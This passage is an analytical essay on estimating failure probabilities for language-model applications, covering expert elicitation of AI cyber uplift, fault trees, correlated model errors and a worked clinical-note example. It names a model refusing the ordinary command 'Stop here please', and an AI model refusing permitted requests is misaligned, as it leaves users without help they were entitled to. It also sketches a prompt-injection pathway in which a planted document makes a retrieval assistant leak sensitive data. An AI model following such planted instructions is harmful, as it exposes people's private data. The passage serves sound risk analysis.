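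The baseline models without AI use figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the previous two or three years. Success rates for individual steps were hard to find, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims may not report or even notice an attack. The baselines therefore mix counts with judgement. One specialist reviewed each baseline model, but a reviewer who sees a finished model may be reluctant to change its numbers much.

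Experts estimated the effect of AI by linking each factor to a model's results on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the scenario about fraudulent emails had the largest estimated increase from the AI of autumn 2025. That estimate depends on a guess that skill at technical puzzles is some indication of skill at writing a convincing email.

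### Human and simulated experts

Only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies, had a human panel. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. They gave estimates in two rounds, with an online workshop in between. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The process took weeks or months.

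That would have been impractical for all nine scenarios, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary specialists and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, so its answers could be compared with those of the human experts.

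The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied to get the total expected loss. If a panel's estimates were 55% lower on each of the three quantities, its total would be about one-eleventh as large (0.45^3 = 0.09). The human panel did predict much larger increases in total risk than the simulated panel, in some cases more than ten times as large.

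The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Giving one language model five expert descriptions is a weak substitute for asking five people, because every answer shares that model's errors. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

But the human panel is not a reliable standard either. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. The comparison shows how far the panels differ, but it can't show which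 is more accurate because nobody knows the true values.

### From estimates to a range of losses

The models are Bayesian networks in which benchmark results influence the factors. An analyst can set a result, such as "solves 55% of Cybench", and every factor that depends on it changes. A computer fits a probability curve to each expert's best guess and range. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values, repeating this step many times to produce a distribution of expected yearly losses.

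Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves the relationship between that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers making ten attempts each, and another expects ten attackers making one attempt each. Their totals are 1,000 and 10 attempts, which average 505. Averaging each factor first gives 55 attackers making 5.5 attempts each, or about 300 attempts in total, because it mixes the first expert's high estimates with the second's low ones.

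In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than with none. This doesn't show that AI makes most kinds of attack worse, because Murray and colleagues selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. No single one of the four factors contributed most to the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never did. With an AI that could solve every benchmark task, the estimated losses were higher still, and in most scenarios their distributions were wider.

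In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, but part of the fall came from the way the models handled ranges. For quantities, the average of each curve is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, so the estimated risk could fall even if nobody believed that AI had made attackers less effective. In an invented example, the baseline has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 120, with a mean of 35. If a simulated expert then gives 15, 24 and 40 for attackers with AI, the most likely value rises by a fifth, but the mean falls to 25.

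Each result comes with a band covering the middle half of the distribution, so the band is much narrower than a 95% range. For the human panel, the average lay above this band, so more than three-quarters of the sampled losses were below the average. A few very high estimates determined that average. The distribution describes uncertainty about the long-run average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so it can't give the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

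### An assisted attacker is not a failing application

These studies model an attacker assisted by a language model, so more mistakes by the model would lower the risk, whereas in a fault tree for a clinical summariser they would raise it. None of SaferAI's numbers can therefore serve as the failure probability of a language-model application.

They still matter here because they are the most fully quantified work on risks involving language models. They define their factors, use named procedures to obtain ranges, and carry those ranges through the calculation to the result. An analyst of an application could copy these methods. She might show clinicians a summariser's error counts on test records and ask how often they would expect the same errors on their own ward. This requires much less extrapolation than estimating a criminal's success from a hacking puzzle, and staff could later check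 the answer on the ward.

Both studies assume that the attacker has full access to the AI's abilities, and Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability of access once safeguards improve. This multiplier should apply only to the increase in the chance of success due to AI. If the chance of success is 25% without AI and 45% with it, and half of attackers get access, the overall chance is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 35%. Multiplying the whole 45% by a half would give 22.5%, which wrongly assumes that attackers without AI never succeed. The same error can occur in a fault tree for an application wherever a safeguard removes only part of a risk.

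### Bands instead of point probabilities

Some analysts use wide probability bands instead of exact probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a spreadsheet tool for this. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world, and write scenarios in which each could lead to harm. They place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands and one of six severity bands. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The severity bands run from one death or $10 million of damage to 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

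One of their examples concerns a language-model application, an assistant that answers questions from a store of documents:

1. The assistant can add outside documents to its store.
2. Somebody plants a document with misleading data or hidden instructions.
3. The assistant processes the document and stores it.
4. During a routine question, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
5. It sends sensitive data to someone who should not have it, which breaches people's privacy.

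Wisakanto and colleagues use the example to show how to trace a pathway, but they don't assign it any bands. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that somebody plants such a document within a year, a 50% chance that the assistant stores it, and a 10% chance that it then leaks the data. The product is 0.005, or 1 in 200, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the leak would cost between $10 million and $200 million, the table gives a risk level of 3.

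If the inputs are guesses, an assessor can more honestly give a band than a figure of 0.005, but the bands can't remove the uncertainty. If an assessor knew only that each of three steps had a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could lie anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. That range covers three bands, and users of the tool are expected to choose one. The scale also has a gap between the second-lowest band, which stops at 1 in 100 million, and the lowest, which starts at 1 in a trillion. The aviation target that Wisakanto and colleagues cite, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, would fall in this gap.

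The risk levels reflect the size of a risk better than risk priority numbers do, because the bands grow by multiplication. Seven combinations of likelihood and severity have a risk level of 4. Calculated from the bottom of each band, their expected deaths range from 0.01 to 0.4, a forty-fold difference, while their severity ranges from one death to 3.5 million. The scale is too coarse for a hospital, though, because an error that kills one patient is in the same severity band as an error that kills 19.

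The tool's summary shows only the highest risk level in each category, so that averaging can't hide a serious scenario. But this can hide an accumulation of smaller ones. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of 1 in 200, the probability that at least one occurs is about 5%, which is one band higher than any of them alone. A fault tree would show this combined probability at its OR gate.

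### The case against quantifying

Critics of quantification say that a language model's failure modes are hard to list in advance. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this argument and compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

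Overlooking a failure mode can distort the total probability more than estimating one poorly. Suppose experts list ten failure modes with a combined probability of 0.001 and a range from 0.0005 to 0.002. If they have overlooked one with a probability of 0.01, the true figure is about 0.011, more than five times the top of their range. Better estimates of the ten listed modes and more careful pooling would narrow the range without bringing it closer to the true figure. Elicited numbers can therefore give false precision, and widening the ranges is only a partial remedy because experts give no range for a scenario they have overlooked.

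The 2025 catalogue *From nuclear safety to LLM security* proposes strategies that don't require probabilities. In the planted-document example, one such strategy might be to give the assistant no means of sending data outside the company. It then couldn't leak data by that route, however often somebody planted a document. This would also protect against causes that nobody has thought of, but the assistant could no longer send anything useful either. A company that can't take every precaution still has to decide which risks are large enough to justify one, and that involves judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes the judgement down.

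People who favour numbers reply that a written estimate exposes its assumptions, so others can correct it. The Cybench pilot supports the claim that estimates expose assumptions. If the experts had said only that AI "may help" criminals, both groups could have agreed. Because the experts gave figures, Murray and colleagues could trace the disagreement to one question, whether success at isolated puzzles carries over to real attacks. They recommend studies that compare people's performance with and without AI, which could help settle the question.

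The second half is harder to defend for cyber attacks, because no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to the number of attackers or the damage they do. Experts can disagree about such an estimate for years without any outcome showing which of them is wrong.

Analysts can test an estimate for an application against evidence much sooner. Suppose a doctor guesses that 5% of notes contain a serious error, and the analyst gives that guess the same weight as finding one error in 20 notes. If staff then check 400 notes over a few weeks and find two errors, the combined estimate is 3 in 420, or 0.7%, and the original guess has little effect on it.

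The objection about unlisted failures is also weaker for an application if the analyst sorts failures by effect. Nobody can list every reason a summariser might go wrong, but a wrong summary must either contain something it shouldn't or lack something it should contain. The analyst can count both kinds of error without knowing their causes. This is harder for agents with many tools, which can do harm in ways that no such division would usefully capture.

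### Problems the 2026 workshop left open

Regulators have started to ask for this kind of modelling before anyone has agreed how to do it. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling without defining them. A workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probability and governance discussed what was missing, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* groups the unanswered questions under five headings:

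- Structure: what kinds of data a risk model should use, how to build it, and whether to use several models together.
- Scope: how much of the range of possible harms to cover, and in how much detail.
- Evidence: how to combine different sources and how to elicit estimates from experts.
- Validation: how to judge whether a model is any good, and how to keep track of its assumptions as they go out of date.
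- Governance: who should build, check and oversee the models.

Murray, Papadatos and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so people who developed the methods described above agree that these problems are unsolved. They are mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks and the loss of control over AI. Most of the problems are easier for a hospital with a note-writing tool, because it can limit the scope to one kind of document and validate an estimate by checking notes.

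## Combining the probabilities and checking the assumptions shared with perception

Once an analyst has a probability for every basic event, from counts or experts, calculating the fault tree's result takes minutes. The validity of that result depends on the assumptions behind the gates. Engineers working on automated driving face the same problem because their cars rely on neural networks to recognise other vehicles and pedestrians. One of their fault trees is a useful reference case because it states its assumptions.

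### The hazardous-braking tree

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) analysed a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle ahead. A neural network detects the vehicle in each frame from a camera or laser sensor, and a tracker follows it from frame to frame. Another component estimates the car's own speed, and simple rules determine how hard to brake.

Missing the vehicle in one frame is harmless, because the car can brake harder a moment later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define the basic event as a pattern of misses long enough to cause a crash. They tested how long that is by running real driving software in a simulator, where the car normally stops within 56 frames. When the network missed the vehicle in 23 consecutive frames, none of 100 runs ended in a collision. With 24 misses, 17% did, and with 27, all did. They had calculated a safe limit of 16 consecutive misses,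 which was cautious.

The top event is hazardous braking, and two errors can cause it. Either the car misses the vehicle for too long (M), or it underestimates its own speed so badly that it brakes too gently (S). The tree splits the top event into three cases that cannot occur together:

P(top event) = P(M without S) + P(S without M) + P(M and S)

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then simplify this in two steps. The two errors are independent in their system, so they multiply the probabilities within each case. Both probabilities are also small, so they treat the chance that either error is absent as 1 and drop the case where both occur. That leaves:

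P(top event) ≈ P(M) + P(S)

The paper gives no figures for M and S. If the two probabilities were 0.001 and 0.002, the exact combined probability would be 0.002998 and the approximation would be 0.003.

The proposed way to estimate P(M) is to sort test drives by conditions such as weather and type of vehicle, and count how often the whole pattern of misses occurs in each group. This is much safer than multiplying the miss rates of single frames. Suppose the network misses 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of 24 or more in 56 frames would be about 2 in 10 billion. If the network instead missed one vehicle in ten in every frame, because of that vehicle's unusual shape, the miss rate per frame would be the same but the chance would be 10%.

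### A bounded operating domain

Carmakers specify an automated system's operational design domain, which is where and when it may drive, for example only on motorways in dry weather. Engineers can then collect test data for all the conditions they expect, using published catalogues of road users, road layouts and weather. If errors are too common in fog, the carmaker can exclude fog from the domain. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also reserve part of the permitted crash rate for conditions that nobody thought of.

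*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken driving commands, also relies on this assumption. It bases its safety argument on two road-vehicle standards, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and limits the argument to a defined application. The 30 test commands covered highways, intersections and parking, but speech recognition turned one command into a sentence in Welsh and another into the single word "you". Both times the language model still chose an action, which happened to be the expected one, even though the system was not designed for such text.

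*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the braking tree. Three language models each read an official web page about a chemical and list its hazard statements, and a majority vote decides which statements to keep. The paper estimates each model's failure probability, combines the three using the majority-vote rule, and gives a range for the result. This meets the definition of level four, although the paper tested a pipeline on nine substances rather than a service in daily use.

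Tunctürk and colleagues divided requests into those about substances with one hazard statement and those about substances with several, and assumed that these would make up 20% and 80% of use. Work on perception also assumes a usage profile, but Tunctürk and colleagues took the idea from software reliability engineering.

The declared mix of requests has a large effect on the estimated failure rate. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in none of its 20 runs on substances with one statement and in 30 of its 70 runs on the others. It would fail on 34% of requests with the declared mix and on 9% with the opposite mix. No log of real use supports either mix. A company would also struggle to get the true mix from its logs, because a request's category depends on the right answer, which the company doesn't know when the request arrives. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting requests by something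 visible in advance, such as the size of the molecule.

They also varied the share of single-statement substances from 5% to 35%, which widened the range for the voting system from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. This covers a change in the proportions but not a new kind of request. If 5% of users asked about mixtures of chemicals and the system failed on half of those requests, its failure rate would rise by more than two percentage points.

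### An agreed right answer for each input

Engineers can mark each detection as right or wrong because they can measure the true value, such as the distance to a parked car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that this works only for perception. A prediction of what another driver will do, or a plan for the car's next move, has no true answer to check it against. Many language-model tasks are more like planning, since two good summaries of the same record can differ in almost every sentence.

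Tunctürk and colleagues share the assumption but chose a task that suits it. An output counts as correct only if its hazard statements exactly match those listed by the European Chemicals Agency. Even so, three of the nine substances had no harmonised EU classification, so the agency's page showed the one used by industry. For the drug clozapine, the answer treated as correct was therefore just the classification that most companies had submitted.

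Feakins and colleagues had no answer key, so they compared the models with keyword rules. The models agreed with the rules on 57% to 70% of commands, and the paper says clearly that these rates measure agreement, not correctness. An analyst who used the 30% to 43% disagreement rates as failure probabilities would count some sensible actions as failures and miss any mistake shared by the rules and the models. For "Please speed up", for example, the rules and all four models chose a change to the left lane, although the driver may have only wanted to go faster.

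Errors in the reference answers can distort a measured failure rate in either direction. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of inputs and the reference is wrong on 4%. If the two are never wrong on the same input, the measured rate is 9%. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time the reference is wrong, the measured rate is 1%.

People sometimes can't agree on how many answers there are. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) asked language models to list the components of a machine described in a patent. "Front radar", "obstacle detection sensor" and "LiDAR unit" may all name one component, and Chen and Fleming found no firm rule for deciding whether they do. The grader therefore has to decide whether a list with all three has one correct entry or three.

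### Independent failures

Missed detections and speed errors are plausibly independent, because the car can measure its speed with a wheel sensor that doesn't depend on the camera. Assuming independence also makes little difference in the braking tree. Either error is enough to cause the top event, so with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the probability of the top event must be between 0.002 and 0.003, however closely the errors are related.

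At an AND gate, the chance that both errors occur is 0.000002 if they are independent, but it could be as high as 0.001, 500 times as high, if they are dependent. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore warn that engineers must model joint failures explicitly when safety relies on redundant parts, such as a camera and a laser sensor that detect the same obstacle.

Language-model applications have an AND gate wherever one part checks another. The usual correction is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of each part's failures that come from a cause affecting all of them. For two checks that each miss a share q of errors:

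P(both miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each of the two checks misses 10% of errors and 30% of those misses have a common cause, together they miss 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5% of errors. The first term covers common causes and the second covers separate misses that coincide. If all misses were independent, the two checks would together miss 1% of errors.

| β | Errors that both checks miss |
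|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta factor as the default method in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for parts that share their design, environment or maintenance. These hardware values are a poor guide for two prompts to the same language model, because the prompts share almost everything.

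Tunctürk and colleagues also use a beta factor from reliability engineering, so again the assumption is shared with perception. Its value has little effect on their results. Raising the common-cause share from 0 to 100% widens the voting system's failure range only from 3.6–6.2% to 3.6–7.2%.

This offers little reassurance because the formula defines the common cause as a share of the best model's failures, and the best model, GPT-5-mini, never failed. The vote is mainly at risk when the two weaker models fail together. On substances with several statements, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 10% of runs and Qwen in 43%. Both would fail in 4.3% of runs if their failures were independent and in up to 10% if not, but a formula based on GPT-5-mini's failures can't represent this difference.

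If their failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen should both have failed in about three of the 70 runs, but the vote failed in only one. However, all seven of Gemini's failures concerned a single substance, and Qwen failed in every run on three substances. If Gemini's difficult substance had been one of those three, the two models would have failed together seven times. The prediction averages outcomes of zero and seven, so one more substance could have changed the result greatly.

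Ten runs on one chemical are therefore not ten separate tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the voting system's range widened to 4.8–40.7%, and the range for GPT-5-mini alone widened from 0.05–3.6% to 0.4–33.5%. This evidence doesn't show whether the vote is better or worse than the best model.

The tree also includes failure of the vote-counting step, which is easy to forget. Every answer passes through that step, so its failure is a minimal cut set with one member. If it failed on 5% of requests, the low end of the voting system's range would be 8.3%, about the same as for Gemini alone, so adding the other models would help very little.

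### How often models make the same mistake

Doubts about independent checks are older than language models. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested whether having separate teams write the same program would keep their mistakes from coinciding, and found that the programs still failed together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% on one large collection of test results and 60% on another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. For one closely related pair, it was 97%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models from the same company.

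These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not beta factors. If two models were each wrong on 20% of questions, independently, both would be wrong on 4%. If they agreed on 60% of those, they would give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions. An analyst needs the 2.4% figure if the application accepts an answer whenever two models agree.

Voting across many models can fail when the models agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

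Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model failed (5.2%, with a 95% range of 3.0% to 8.1%). A prediction based on correlations between pairs of models gave only 2.1%. An analyst who measures dependence between two checks and extends it to five may therefore still underestimate how often all five fail together. Some of the 17 problems may have had wrong reference answers, which would exaggerate the overlap. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also concludes that correlated errors keep the error rate above a floor, however many models are added.

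The pattern is similar in other kinds of work:

- **Forecasting.** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the effective sample size formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.
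- **Programming.** *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting brought less than half of the improvement that independence would predict. Using different models helped somewhat, but varying the style of prompt made almost no difference.
- **Medicine.** *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found questions on which all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer, a failure that a majority vote cannot catch.

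Agents that talk to one another are even less independent, because one agent can persuade the rest to accept its mistake. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, enlarging a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Agents that began with the right answer but were outnumbered failed to change the group's final answer in 13.5% of discussions and succeeded in only 5.8%. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

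A team can easily measure the dependence between its two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and compares all 25 pairs of answers. The score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer divided by the number with at least one wrong answer. If a miss counts as a wrong answer, the two checks that each miss 10% of errors would score about 5% if they were independent and 21% with a beta factor of 30%.

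### Do repeated queries make omissions exponentially rarer?

Chen and Fleming make a much stronger claim for asking again. Their system, EVE, puts the same request to a language model up to four times in different words and pools the answers. If each query finds a given item with probability p, and the queries are independent, then:

P(all n queries miss the item) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability of an omission therefore falls exponentially with the number of queries. In the paper's example p is 0.6, so four queries miss an item with a probability of 0.4⁴ = 0.026 and find it with a probability of 0.974. The paper's table prints the calculation as 1 − 0.6⁴, which equals 0.870, but the 0.974 beside it is correct.

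The algebra is sound, so everything depends on whether the queries are independent. Chen and Fleming tested EVE with four models on a dataset built from 100 patents. The first column of percentages below shows their results, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic:

| Queries | Items found | Items found if queries were independent | Share of still-missing items that the latest query found |
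|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 65.6% | 66% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 88.1% | 65% |
| 3 | 90.7% | 95.9% | 23% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 98.6% | 15% |

The second query lowered the miss rate almost exactly as much as independence predicts, and a developer who tried only two might well have believed the formula. The items still missing after that were hard to find however the request was worded, perhaps because the patent mentioned a component only indirectly. After four queries the models had still missed 7.9% of items, nearly six times the predicted 1.4%. Chen and Fleming report this levelling off and attribute it to the ambiguity of natural language. An ambiguous sentence misleads the models on every query, so their explanation describes a common cause, which their proof rules out.

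Pooling the answers also lets in more wrong items. The share of listed items that were correct fell from 57% with one query to 17% with four. EVE therefore has the model vote on each item, up to four times. Voting raised the share of correct items to 74% but also removed some correct ones, so the share of items found fell from 92.1% to 81.4%. The finished list omits 18.6% of items, compared with 34.4% for a single query, so 0.186 is the figure to use in a fault tree for "the finished list omits a component", at least for those models and patents.

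Chen and Fleming prove an exponential bound for the voting stage too. If each of m independent votes is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong decision is at most:

2 × exp(−(m/2) × (2p − 1)²)

With their values of four votes and p = 0.7, the bound is 1.45. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for a system of this size. Lowering the bound to 1% would require 67 independent votes.

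These proofs assume independence, as work on perception does, but the assumption doesn't come from that work. Chen and Fleming cite work on a road-vehicle standard as a source for the hazard analysis they automate, but they take their bound from probability textbooks. They also share the assumption of a bounded domain, since they assume the document contains everything needed for the answer.

### Small probabilities

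In the braking tree, adding the two probabilities is harmless because long patterns of misses should be rare. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the sum is 0.7. The three cases in the tree give the exact answer for independent causes:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.58

The same assumption underlies the delegation-risk website's example of harmful code, which adds the probabilities of its three routes. The error there is negligible because the most likely route has a probability of one in a million. Measured failure rates for language-model applications are often far higher. Naveed and colleagues' judges found 670 faulty stages in 1,500 runs of retrieval pipelines. Some runs had several faulty stages, so 37% of runs had a fault, whereas adding the failure rates of the stages would give 45%.

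The sum has the advantage over the exact formula of needing no assumption about independence. The top event would have a probability of 0.7 if the two causes never occurred together, and 0.4 if the rarer cause occurred only alongside the other. The figure of 0.58 is right only for independent causes, while 0.7 is an upper limit in every case. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore report 0.7 as a limit, but not as an estimate.

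Used as an estimate, the sum also exaggerates the value of repairs. If the causes are independent, eliminating the one with a probability of 0.3 lowers the risk from 0.58 to 0.40. The reduction is 0.18 rather than 0.3 because the other cause would have spoiled many of the same cases anyway. With four independent causes at 0.3 each, the exact risk is 0.76, but the sum is 1.2, which is obviously wrong because a probability cannot exceed 1.

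### A model that stays fixed

A carmaker decides when to replace the neural network in its cars and can repeat the tests first, but a company that rents a language model over the internet often can't. Feakins and colleagues note that such companies have little control over how a model is trained or tested, whereas engineers previously built machine-learning components for one purpose.

Tunctürk and colleagues also assume that the models stay fixed, but they did not ensure this. They saved copies of the chemical pages, so anyone can repeat the test on the same inputs. But they identified GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash without dated versions, so the providers could change the models behind those names. There is no evidence that either model changed, but if someone repeats the test next year and Gemini fails more often, it will be hard to tell whether the model is different or the first result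 was luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* avoids this problem by recording exact dated versions.

Feakins and colleagues measured the effect of changing the model in the same system. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the driving software took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the language-model step alone averaged 17.5 seconds and once took 103 seconds. But GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please", which the other three models obeyed. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with Gemini would remove this refusal but make a late response far more likely, so a single adjustment to the old top-event probability would not be enough.

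Adding new results to old counts can also hide a change in the error rate. Suppose a team found 20 errors in 1,000 answers, a rate of 2%, and an update then doubled the true rate to 4%. In the next 200 answers, the team would expect eight errors. Adding these to the old count would give 28 in 1,200, or 2.3%, which is barely above the old rate. Looking at the new answers separately is better but not conclusive, because eight or more errors in 200 would occur about one time in 20 even at the old rate.

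An update can raise the risk even if it makes every part more accurate. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors with a beta factor of 10%, so that together they miss 1.8%. The operator then moves both to newer models from one provider, and each now misses only 5%. Accurate models from the same provider tend to make the same mistakes, so suppose the beta factor rises to 40%. Together the checks now miss 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.03² = 0.0209, or 2.1% of errors. Testing each check separately would show that its miss rate had halved, but would not reveal the increase in errors that get past both.

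## Working one clinical fault tree through and testing its answer

A clinic that uses a language model to write up consultations may want to know how often a serious made-up statement ends up in a patient's record. Published studies contain enough numbers for a rough estimate. The fault tree below combines those numbers as an illustration. None of the studies combined them this way, and the result does not describe any real clinic.

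- **Top event: a major hallucination remains in a signed clinical note** (AND gate)
  - Basic event H: the draft note contains at least one major hallucination
  - Basic event V: the clinician signs the note without correcting it

A major hallucination is again one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The unit of exposure is one signed note, so the probability of H must be per note.

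### Converting a rate per sentence into a rate per note

Asgari and colleagues found 84 major hallucinations in 12,999 sentences, or 0.00646 per sentence. The sentences came from 450 notes, so the average note had 28.9 of them. If errors occur independently, the share of notes with at least one is:

P(H) = 1 − (1 − 0.00646)^28.9 = 0.171

Multiplying the sentence rate by 28.9 instead gives 0.187, which is the average number of major hallucinations per note.

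The 84 errors can't have affected more than 84 notes, so P(H) is at most 18.7%. It could be much lower if errors cluster in a few notes. The published counts show some clustering, with 25 of the 84 errors coming from the 25 notes of Experiment 5. Calculating that experiment separately lowers the estimate of P(H) from 17.1% to about 16%.

A newer study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how strong clustering can be. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, tools that draft a note from a consultation. Language models searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and two models from different families then tried to refute each important candidate. This left 618 findings, but several could describe the same error, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

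If those 265 errors had been spread independently, they would have affected 37% of the notes. In fact 31.3% of the notes had at least one, or 177 notes with an average of 1.5 errors each. Another way of grouping the duplicates gives 352 to 529 distinct errors, or two to three per affected note. Applying these averages to the 84 major hallucinations gives:

| Major hallucinations per affected note | Notes affected, out of 450 | P(H) |
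|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 18.7% |
| 1.09 (independent errors) | 77 | 17.1% |
| 1.5 | 56 | 12.4% |
| 2 | 42 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 28 | 6.2% |

The lower rows probably overcorrect. The scribe errors include omissions and were more common than major hallucinations, and common errors occur together in the same note more often than rare ones do. Anyone with the original labels could avoid the conversion by counting the affected notes.

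### Adding the clinician who signs

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that marks suspect sentences in a medical summary and source passages that the summary may have left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors, each reviewed 25 documents. They edited the summaries and highlighted anything important that was missing. The software's marks appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews.

| | Without marks | With marks |
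|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinicians found themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that either the clinicians or the software found | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Hallucinated sentences that the clinicians removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% includes omissions that the software marked but the clinician may have ignored, so it isn't the share of omissions that clinicians catch. The rise from 50.4% to 60.3% could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

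An analyst who knew only the 50.4% might borrow it for hallucinations. Clinicians would then miss 49.6% of them, and the top-event probability would be 0.171 × 0.496 = 0.085, or 8.5% of signed notes. But noticing that something is missing is a different task from noticing that something is false. The study's figure for hallucinated sentences is a better match. Without marks, clinicians left 53% of these sentences unchanged, which gives:

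P(top event) = 0.171 × 0.53 = 0.091

That is about one in eleven signed notes. The two answers are close only because the clinicians happened to be about equally good at both tasks.

The 53% applies to sentences, while P(H) applies to notes. If a note has two major hallucinations, the clinician has to correct both. If the clinician's lapses are independent, allowing for this raises the answer to 9.4%, a difference too small to matter here.

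The software can't count as a second safeguard in the tree until somebody shows that clinicians act on its flags. A later version flagged 73 of 83 hallucinated sentences that clinicians had identified, so it missed 12%. Adding that miss rate to the AND gate would cut the answer to 0.171 × 0.12 × 0.53 = 0.011, but this assumes that clinicians correct every sentence the software flags. In the trial they edited 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so there is no evidence that the flags led to more corrections.

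Other evidence on how much clinicians miss varies widely:

- *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the scribe study, cites research in which radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words. It calls the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound, for a task in which clinicians had the source document beside them.
- *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one invention in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the sixth was the least experienced. A miss rate of one in six sounds good, but it comes from a single error.
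- *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. That implies a miss rate of about 12%.

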